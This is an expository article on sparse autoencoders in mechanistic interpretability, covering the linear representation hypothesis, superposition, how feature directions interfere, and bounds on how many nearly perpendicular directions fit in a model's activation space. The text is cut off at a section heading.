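# The linear representation hypothesis and bounded feature interference in sparse dictionary learning

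## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for analysing the numbers inside a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, whose meanings are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. The methods try to rewrite each list as a sum of a few parts from a large set, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a bug in a program. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that AI safety motivates much of this work, since a developer who understood a model's internals might detect behaviour that outside testing misses.

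The rewriting works only if, roughly, the network represents each property of the text as a fixed direction in the space of these lists, and the directions overlap little enough that each property can still be read accurately. Researchers dispute both conditions.

### Activations, directions and neurons

Current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds something to that list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running sum, which the field calls the residual stream, as

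$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The attention part moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. An activation is the list of $d$ numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token, so it can be treated as a vector $x$ in a $d$-dimensional space. In the residual stream of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096.

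A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", with a value $z_i$ on each input. If the network stores the feature linearly, the feature adds $z_i a_i$ to the activation, where $a_i$ is a fixed vector called the feature direction.

Reading the value back takes a dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. When one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it. For the activation $(3, 4)$, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, the activation's whole length, and the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives zero. A vector used this way to estimate $z_i$ is called a read-out direction, $b_i$.

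A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation. Its value is the dot product of the activation with a vector that has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so every neuron is a direction, but almost all directions mix many neurons. There is some reason to single out neurons inside the MLP, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Bereska and Gavves (2024) call such a set of axes a privileged basis in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The residual stream is built up by addition, which does not single out its coordinates in this way. This difference showed up when Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the units that make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets they found among the MLP's inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets they found among the coordinates of its output.

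### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) describes three in one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model: one responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. An older experiment suggests that most neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites this experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

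The standard explanation for neurons that carry several features is superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if the number of features $m$ exceeds $d$, some feature directions must overlap and some neurons must carry several features.

However, polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Two neurons can represent two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each feature now affects both neurons, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the two directions are still orthogonal, and the dot product of the activation vector with the first direction is still exactly $z_1$, whatever the value of $z_2$. Because of cases like this, *Feature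 Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which rotation does not change, rather than by how individual neurons respond.

Why would training leave features off the neuron axes, if the axes are privileged? *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that purely linear layers allow a change of axes without any change in the output, and that the nonlinear step discourages this only somewhat. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds more specific reasons. Training may settle on a solution that is good but not optimal, and when two features rarely occur together there is little pressure to separate them. Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A small network can multiply two numbers through the identity

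$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

and an observer who varies one input at a time will then find neurons that fire when either $x$ or $y$ is large, although the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. Bereska and Gavves also list noise during training, which can spread a single feature redundantly over several neurons. None of this amounts to a demonstration in a real language model. The post offers none, and it grants that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of what researchers observe.

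In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on the GPT-2 count, went further and argued in an essay that the field had misread its evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was treated as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects V-shaped contours and also fires for flames and fox faces. He thinks neurons in language models add related functions, as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a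 neuron, counted separately) were classified as having one main function.

It is unclear how much this overturns. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with the earlier figure of 1.7%, but thezvi warns against comparing such before-and-after figures directly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), from the same month, gives his objection some support. It scored neurons against the units of transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate the computation of an MLP. Neurons did about as well when the test used only the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse when it sampled their whole range of activity. A neuron can therefore appear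 to have one meaning when it is most active but have several at weaker activations. In Cammarata's favour, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons to account almost fully for verb agreement, no more than the number of sparse dictionary units they needed. This shows that neurons can be compact units for one task, but not that each neuron has a single meaning.

In dictionary learning, the remedy depends on the cause. If the features are perpendicular and merely rotated, a change of axes recovers all of them and $d$ dictionary entries suffice. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, and the dictionary needs more than $d$ entries. Cammarata's audit provides evidence about the cause only for MLP neurons. Many dictionaries are applied to the residual stream, which has no privileged neurons to audit.

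### From sparse coding to language models

Dictionaries with more elements than the space has dimensions predate language models. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained one to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs from a few active elements at a time. The learned elements were short, oriented edges, similar to the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. The current tools descend directly from their method, sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues recount.

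Others then applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) collect the results in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues found that a sparse code reached 92% precision on a test of human interpretability, compared with 46% for a standard way of compressing the same vectors. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to pick the odd word out of a set, and accuracy rose from 57% with the raw vectors to 71% with sparse ones. By 2021, Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to BERT, an early transformer.

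Researchers soon began applying sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that learn such a dictionary, to language models. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* traces this work from a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey to two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Bricken's group split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). Enthusiasm then cooled, partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different maps of the same model. The method is still in use. Neuronpedia, an online library of interpretability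 tools, includes autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of mostly zero numbers, then rebuilds the activation from that list. The units that hold the list are called latents. The designer chooses how many there are, normally more than $d$. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested had eight latents for each dimension of $x$.

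The first half, the encoder, computes for each latent

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_i \cdot (x - c) + t_i\big).$$

It subtracts a fixed vector $c$, which recentres the activations, and takes the dot product with the latent's read-out direction $b_i$. Then it adds an offset $t_i$ and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative offset works as a threshold, so that weak readings vanish too. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by a direction $a_i$ and adds everything up:

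$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, a_i.$$

Ideally, each decoder direction $a_i$ matches the direction of one of the network's own features, but the construction does not guarantee this.

Training adjusts $a_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $t_i$ over a very large number of activations so as to lower the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly in many ways that have no useful interpretation. Designers usually also fix the decoder directions at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A popular variant drops the penalty and replaces the ReLU with a Top-k step, which keeps the $k$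 largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. The user must choose $k$ in advance, although the number of features present may vary between tokens. Training uses no labels, so people or other language models name the latents afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

A case with two dimensions and three latents can be worked by hand. Shi and colleagues discuss an arrangement of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of $-0.5$. Let the encoder and decoder both use these directions, with $c$ and every $t_i$ equal to zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

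If only feature 1 is present, with value 2, the activation is $2a_1 = (2, 0)$. If feature 2 is also present, with value 1, the activation becomes $(1.5, 0.87)$.

| Latent | Direction | Reading of $(2, 0)$ | After ReLU | Reading of $(1.5, 0.87)$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | $(-0.5, 0.87)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $(-0.5, -0.87)$ | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

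With one feature present, the overlaps produce only negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly, so the loss is the penalty, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

With two features present, the encoder misses the second. Feature 2 contributes 1 to its own reading, but feature 1 contributes $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, so latent 2 stays at zero. The unwanted contribution from feature 1 is called interference. The decoder now returns $(1.5, 0)$, for a squared error of 0.75, a penalty of 0.15 and a loss of 0.90. The correct values $(2, 1, 0)$ would have reconstructed the activation perfectly at a loss of 0.3, so the encoder misses a better code. A Top-k step would not help, because the reading of latent 2 is already zero before selection. If all three features were present with equal strength, the activation would be $(0, 0)$, which, as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder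 could distinguish from an input with no features.

### Probes, steering and the two assumptions

Much of the evidence about features comes from two simpler tools. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a named property from activations. Its weights define a direction for reading out that property. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

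Steering means adding a chosen direction, scaled by some strength, to an activation while the model runs, and observing how the output changes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lee (2024) reports in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers regardless of the question.

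Dictionary learning rests on two assumptions. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The second, bounded interference, is that any two of those directions overlap so little that measuring one feature picks up almost nothing from the others.

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary even where the linear representation hypothesis is false, because training always finds some set of directions that lowers the loss. The latents may then be fragments of something that has no single direction, and a feature that the model stores in another form may have no latent. An auditor who searches the dictionary for signs of deception and clears the model after finding none would be relying on the hypothesis without having checked it.

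If interference is large, the dictionary can contain all the right directions and still give wrong readings. In the example above, a negative overlap kept latent 2 from activating; a positive overlap makes a latent activate for a feature that is absent. Interference also makes steering harder to interpret, because moving an activation along one direction changes the readings of every feature that overlaps with it. The experimenter may then attribute an effect to the wrong feature.

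## The two assumptions stated formally

Most formal statements of the two assumptions derive from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). Later authors kept its central equation but attached different conditions to it, so two papers that use the linear representation hypothesis may rely on different assumptions.

### Decomposability and linearity

Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means a representation breaks up into features that a person can understand one at a time. Linearity means each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Decomposability alone would be of little practical use, because a researcher also has to find the features. Linearity turns that task into a search for directions.

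If features $1, 2, \dots$ are present with values $z_1, z_2, \dots$, a linear representation has the form

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \cdots$$

Chris Olah, the paper's last author, restated this in a 2024 note as two conditions: features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity scales its vector. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Addition fails if the vector for French text changes when the text is also a contract. Scaling fails if a feature's vector changes direction instead of getting longer as the feature gets stronger.

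The word "linear" describes only the step from features to activation. A feature such as whether a text is in French still depends on the words in a complicated, nonlinear way. Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. They considered three definitions and wrote the paper with one in mind, that a feature is roughly something a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. They say they are not firmly attached to this definition. It is also hard to apply because no one has the larger network to check.

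*Toy Models of Superposition* hypothesizes that decomposability and linearity are widespread. Sparsity and small overlaps between feature directions belong to a separate claim, the superposition hypothesis, which the paper suggests holds only in some places. Where it does hold, the network can tolerate interference between features because sparse features are rarely active together and because a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference.

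### Why a network might store features linearly

The main theoretical argument for linearity is based on how networks compute. A network alternates linear maps with nonlinear functions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the linear maps account for the vast majority of the arithmetic. A neuron in the next MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + t)$. If the activation $x$ contains $z_i a_i$, training can set $w$ to a suitable read-out direction $b_i$, and the neuron then receives $z_i$, plus some interference, in a single step. Attention also begins with linear maps, so it can select a direction just as easily. Storing a feature is equally simple because each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. These operations are the addition and scaling in Olah's two conditions.

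Suppose instead that a network marked a feature as present by giving two coordinates the same sign. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ would mean "present", and $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ would mean "absent". No threshold on a single dot product separates these pairs, because any dot product takes opposite values at the two points of each pair. The next layer would need two neurons to compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2),$$

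which is 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Only after that could the network use the feature as a simple quantity, so the code costs an extra step each time.

Elhage and colleagues grant that networks with several layers can build and read such codes. They think networks generally avoid them because they are inefficient, but they call this an intuition. They also note that one can redescribe nonlinear codes as linear ones with more exotic features. In the example, the code becomes linear again if "both coordinates positive" and "both coordinates negative" count as two features with opposite directions, and likewise for the two mixed cases. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute unless someone fixes the list of features in advance.

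The argument also supports only part of the hypothesis. It explains why training would make a feature readable by a dot product if the next layer needs it immediately, but it applies less strongly to information that several later layers decode together. A dot product can also recover a feature even if the activation is not a sum of fixed directions scaled by feature values. For example, if a feature with value $z$ contributed the vector $(z, z^2)$, the first coordinate would give $z$ exactly, but the contribution would follow a curve rather than a fixed direction $a_i$. The argument doesn't imply that few features are active at a time or that their directions overlap little, either.

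### The hypothesis clause by clause

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the hypothesis into a set of assumptions from which they can prove theorems. In the latest version of the paper the list has four clauses:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \qquad \lVert a_i \rVert = 1, \qquad \Pr(z_i = 0) \ge S.$$

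$S$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each feature occurs more rarely as $S$ approaches 1. The list does not include two other conditions, that people can interpret the features and that the directions overlap little.

**The linear sum** matches the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, which only adds up scaled directions. If an activation contains something else, the autoencoder either leaves it as reconstruction error or represents it with latents that correspond to no feature. By itself, this clause excludes no activations, so the content of the hypothesis has to come from the other conditions. For example, if the directions are the $d$ coordinate axes and their $d$ opposites, every possible activation is a sum of them with non-negative values, and a ReLU autoencoder with these $2d$ latents would reconstruct it perfectly. However, about half the latents would be active on every token, and they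 would be no easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

**Non-negative values** match the ReLU, which never returns a negative number. If a model stored temperature along one direction, with hot as positive and cold as negative, a latent with that read-out direction would return zero for every cold input. The autoencoder would need another latent pointing the opposite way. So under this clause, hot and cold count as two features whose directions have a dot product of $-1$. The clause also fixes the sign of each direction, which would otherwise be ambiguous because $z_i a_i$ is the same vector as $(-z_i)(-a_i)$.

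**Unit length** is a convention, not a claim about networks, because halving $a_i$ and doubling $z_i$ leaves the activation unchanged. The length matters when the encoder also uses $a_i$ as its read-out direction. If $a_i$ had length 2, the encoder would compute the latent as $a_i \cdot (z_i a_i) = 4z_i$, and the decoder would return a vector four times too long.

**Sparsity** lets an autoencoder choose between different descriptions of the same activation. When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of feature values can produce the same activation. With the three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier example, the values $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$ both give the activation $(1.5, 0.87)$. Both sets are non-negative, so only the sparsity assumption selects the first, which has fewer active features.

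That preference may not suit everything in an activation. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations also contain a dense, low-dimensional component that the model needs but that has no good sparse description. They suspect this component is a major source of the latents that stay active on a large share of tokens, and they test the idea by adding a small linear channel beside the autoencoder to absorb it. If they are right, an ordinary autoencoder has to use some of its latents to represent the dense component.

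Tang and colleagues mention **interpretability** only when they remark that researchers typically assume each $z_i$ corresponds to a concept people understand. The paper's companion page, *Paper Walkthroughs*, still includes it in the hypothesis itself. Training doesn't require this assumption, since no term in the loss refers to human understanding, and the theorems would hold without it. But people using the dictionary do need it, because without it an autoencoder could recover every direction correctly and still give an auditor features that nobody can name.

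**Small overlap** keeps the reading of one latent from picking up other features. Tang and colleagues do not assume a limit. They define the maximum interference as

$$M = \max_{i \ne j}\; a_i \cdot a_j$$

and carry it through to their result. This differs from the overlap bound $\mu$, which uses absolute values. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, $\mu$ is $0.5$ but $M$ is $-0.5$. The signed version makes sense if only one feature is active at a time, because the ReLU then removes every negative reading. When two features are active, negative overlaps do harm as well: in the earlier example, one of them hid the second feature completely.

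### How well the correct dictionary reconstructs

The method requires the true features to have a low training loss. Tang and colleagues prove a version of this for an autoencoder that uses the true feature directions $a_i$ as both its decoder and read-out directions, so that $b_i = a_i$ and the encoder is the transpose of the feature matrix. They leave out the offsets $c$ and $t_i$.

They then simplify the loss by counting only inputs on which exactly one feature is active. Let this be feature $j$, with value 1. Latent $j$ reads $a_j \cdot a_j = 1$, which is correct. Every other latent $i$ reads $a_i \cdot a_j$, and the ReLU lets this through if it is positive. The decoder returns

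$$\hat{x} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j,\; a_i \cdot a_j > 0} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, a_i,$$

in which everything after $a_j$ is error. If $r_j$ latents are wrongly active, each adds a vector no longer than $M$, so the squared error is at most $r_j^2 M^2$. Let $w_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ occurs alone, multiplied by the average square of its value when it is active. Summing over features gives

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; M^2 \sum_j w_j r_j^2 \;\le\; m^2 M^2 \sum_j w_j.$$

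Since the size of $M$ never exceeds $\mu$, the loss is of order $\mu^2$ for a fixed number of features, and halving the overlaps cuts the bound to a quarter. *Paper Walkthroughs* gives the order as $(1-S)M^2$, because rarer features make every $w_j$ smaller. The factor $(1-S)$ doesn't improve accuracy, since rarer features shrink the total signal in the same proportion.

We can check the result with just two directions, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.1, 0.995)$, whose dot product is 0.1. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the latents are 1 and 0.1. The decoder then returns $(1.01, 0.0995)$, which differs from the activation $(1, 0)$ by a vector of length 0.1. The table also shows the case in which both features have value 1, and repeats both cases with a dot product of $-0.1$.

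| Active features | Overlap | Reading of latent 1 | Reading of latent 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 1 only | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.022 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The first row gives exactly $\mu^2$. A different read-out direction for latent 2 would remove this error, since $b_2 = (0, 1.005)$ is perpendicular to $a_1$ and still reads feature 2 as 1. JumpReLU, a variant of the ReLU that returns a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise, could also remove it. With a threshold of 0.2, it would discard the stray 0.1 and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it would also miss any feature whose true value was below 0.2.

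The theorem is much weaker for large dictionaries. Its final bound is already four times the real loss in the two-direction case. Tang and colleagues generate their test data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and an $M$ of at most 0.1, so $m^2M^2$ can be as large as 10,000. The bound for the correct dictionary can therefore be 10,000 times $\sum_j w_j$, which is the simplified loss of an autoencoder that always returns zero. The real loss may be far smaller, especially if few latents are wrongly active, but the final bound guarantees a lower loss than returning zero only when $M$ is below $1/m$.

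The restriction to one active feature is a further weakness. Tang and colleagues show that the simplified loss differs from the true one by at most $m^2 C (1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. They require $1 - S \le 1/m$, which means at most one active feature per token on average. At that limit the bound equals $C$, which makes it almost uninformative. If features occurred independently at that rate, about a quarter of tokens would still have two or more of them. In the test data, where $S$ is 0.99, an average of ten features are active and the bound is $100C$. Tang and colleagues list the reliance on extreme sparsity among their limitations and say that the bounds may become much worse at the sparsity levels common in practice.

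The theorem shows that the right dictionary scores well when features are extremely rare and nearly perpendicular, but not that training finds this dictionary. The same paper argues that some dictionaries reach zero simplified loss without containing any true features.

### When several features are active

A limit on each pair of directions does not limit the total. Suppose $k$ features are active, none with a value above 1, and the read-out direction for feature $i$ is $a_i$. Then

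$$a_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j).$$

If feature $i$ is one of the $k$ active features, the other $k-1$ can each contribute up to $\mu$, so the reading can be wrong by up to $(k-1)\mu$. If feature $i$ is absent, all $k$ contribute and the error can reach $k\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, a feature with value 1 can give a reading as low as 0.1, while an absent feature can give one as high as 1. No threshold could reliably separate the two cases, even though every pair of directions is within 6 degrees of perpendicular.

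This worst case requires all the overlaps to be at the limit and to have the same sign. That can happen if the directions share a component. For example, if each direction has a component of length 0.32 along a common axis and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another, every pair has a dot product of about 0.1. If the signs of the overlaps are unrelated, the contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is nearer $\mu\sqrt{k-1}$, or 0.3 in this example. How much cancels in a real model therefore depends on whether features that occur together also tend to overlap positively. The theory of Tang and colleagues does not predict this, because it treats features as independent, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often correlated.

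Elhage and colleagues measure interference by summing the squared overlaps $(a_i \cdot a_j)^2$ over all $j \ne i$. Once the sum reaches 1, some group of other features can activate direction $a_i$ as strongly as feature $i$ does. If 1,000 other features each overlap $a_i$ by 0.1, the sum is 10, even if $\mu$ is only 0.1.

The overlap a sparse autoencoder can tolerate therefore depends on the number of active features, $k$. Keeping the error on a present feature within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires, in the worst case, $\mu \le \varepsilon/(k-1)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, overlaps can be at most about 0.011, a ninth of the value in the example.

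### Different claims under one name

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, build this dependence on $k$ into their assumptions. They want to explain why different AI models come to represent the same data in similar ways, and they model an activation as

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is noise. Only $k$ of the $m$ features are active on an input, and the largest overlap must shrink faster than $1/k$, so that $k\mu$ tends to zero. They also require every active value to lie between $\phi/\sqrt{k}$ and $\Phi/\sqrt{k}$, for fixed positive numbers $\phi$ and $\Phi$.

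Read-out requires the lower limit on the values because, even with limited overlap, interference could otherwise hide a sufficiently faint feature. Without noise, the read-out of an absent feature is at most $k \cdot \mu \cdot \Phi/\sqrt{k} = \sqrt{k}\,\mu\Phi$, while the weakest active feature has the value $\phi/\sqrt{k}$. The ratio of the first to the second is $k\mu\Phi/\phi$, which tends to zero, so a threshold can eventually separate present features from absent ones. The same paper describes a looser form of the hypothesis, which keeps the sparse sum and the non-negative values but sets no limit on overlap.

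In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) study image models and make near-perpendicular directions part of the linear representation hypothesis. Their definition requires many more features than dimensions, unit-length directions with overlaps of at most a fixed amount, and at most $k$ active features on each input. It doesn't restrict the sign of the values or require the features to be interpretable.

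| Definition | Sum | Non-negative values | Sparsity | Limit on overlap | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | exact | no | no | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues | exact | yes | each feature is usually zero | no, but the loss bound depends on it | no |
| Bangachev and colleagues, full model | with noise | yes | $k$ active per input | shrinks faster than $1/k$ | no |
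| Mencattini and colleagues | approximate | no | at most $k$ active per input | fixed, for every pair | yes |

The same network can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. A model with fewer features than dimensions, all stored along perpendicular directions, is linear under the definition of Elhage and colleagues but not under that of Mencattini and colleagues. Mencattini and colleagues treat the temperature axis, with hot at one end and cold at the other, as a single feature with positive and negative values. Tang and colleagues can treat it as two features, because their signed measure does not penalise opposite directions. The full model of Bangachev and colleagues forbids both negative values and large negative overlaps, so it excludes the axis unless the zero point is moved.

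Evidence that one definition holds may therefore not support another. For example, finding a direction for French supports the claim that this feature is linear, but it does not show that few features are active at once or that their directions hardly overlap. A sparse autoencoder needs both of these conditions.

The autoencoder also adds an assumption that none of these definitions contains. Its loss is computed separately for each activation, so shuffling an image's patches (the small squares that a vision model processes much as a language model processes tokens) does not change the loss. Mencattini and colleagues argue that the objective in effect treats neighbouring patches as independent, although neighbours often show the same object. They cite a similar objection by Lubana and colleagues about tokens in text. Even if every patch satisfied Mencattini and colleagues' version of the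 hypothesis, the autoencoder could still split one object among several latents.

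## Why many features can share few dimensions

In a layer in superposition, some feature directions must overlap. Two lines of work suggest that this overlap can do little harm. Geometry shows that a high-dimensional space contains an enormous number of directions that barely overlap. Experiments on tiny networks show that they learn to represent extra features once those features are rare enough, although the learned arrangements are quite different from those in the geometric argument.

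### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

As the number of dimensions grows, the angle between two random directions becomes more likely to be close to 90 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of the angle $\theta$ as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In a plane, where $d=2$, all angles are equally likely. When $d$ is large, the density peaks sharply at 90 degrees. For $d = 4{,}096$, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, the density at 80 degrees is less than $10^{-27}$ of the density at 90.

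A simple way of drawing directions shows how large a typical overlap is. Set each coordinate of a vector to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ by tossing a coin. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the vector has length 1. For two such vectors,

$$a_i \cdot a_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} X_\ell,$$

where each $X_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The overlap is therefore an average of $d$ coin tosses. It has mean zero and variance $1/d$, which makes its typical size $1/\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions that is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and the angle is typically within a degree or so of perpendicular.

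### How many directions fit

The overlap bound $\mu$ applies to the worst pair rather than the typical one, and a large collection has many pairs that could break it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, count the directions with a standard two-step argument. The first step is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent bounded numbers lands far from its mean. For a single pair it gives

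$$\Pr\big(|a_i \cdot a_j| > \mu\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\mu^2}{2}\right).$$

The second step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Since $m$ directions form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is at most

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\cdot 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\mu^2}{2}\right) \le m^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\mu^2}{2}\right).$$

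If the right-hand side is no larger than some failure probability $\delta$, a random draw of $m$ directions works with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \le \sqrt{\delta}\; e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this becomes $m \le 0.1\,e^{1024\mu^2}$.

| Overlap bound $\mu$ | Exponent $1024\mu^2$ | Guaranteed number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.56 | 1 |
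| 0.10 | 10.24 | about 2,800 |
| 0.15 | 23.04 | about $1.0 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 0.20 | 40.96 | about $6 \times 10^{16}$ |

The guarantee in the second row, 2,800 directions with overlaps up to 0.1, is worse than simply using the 4,096 coordinate axes, which don't overlap at all. The guarantee exceeds 4,096 directions only when $\mu$ reaches about 0.102.

Doubling $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the number of directions by about $2 \times 10^{13}$, because the exponent contains $\mu^2$. A typical overlap is $1/64$, so 0.1 is 6.4 times the typical size and 0.2 is 12.8 times. Hoeffding's bound on the probability that a pair's overlap exceeds $\mu$ falls from about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ to about $5 \times 10^{-36}$. The number of pairs a collection can contain before one probably exceeds $\mu$ rises by the same factor, and the number of directions rises by the square root of that factor. The exponent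 also grows with the number of dimensions. At $\mu = 0.1$, a layer with 8,192 dimensions is guaranteed to fit about 78 million directions.

Some of the weakness at $\mu = 0.1$ comes from the proof. Cai and colleagues work out how the largest overlap among $m$ random directions behaves when $d$ is large and $m$ does not grow too fast. Apart from a random fluctuation, it satisfies

$$d\,\mu_{\max}^2 \approx 4\ln m - \ln\ln m.$$

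For 4,096 dimensions, their formula gives roughly 12,000 random directions with a 99% chance that every overlap stays below 0.1, and roughly 100,000 with an even chance. The guarantee is therefore about four times too low when the allowed chance of failure is 1%. But both have the same main term, $4\ln m$, so the exponential growth comes from random directions, not the method of counting.

The Hoeffding count guarantees that 34 million directions, about as many as the features Templeton and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, can fit in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.14. Whether that overlap is small enough depends on how many features are active together. For ten active features and a tolerated error of 0.1, the worst-case limit from the previous section was 0.011, which is below the typical overlap of two random directions in this space.

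### The smallest possible overlap

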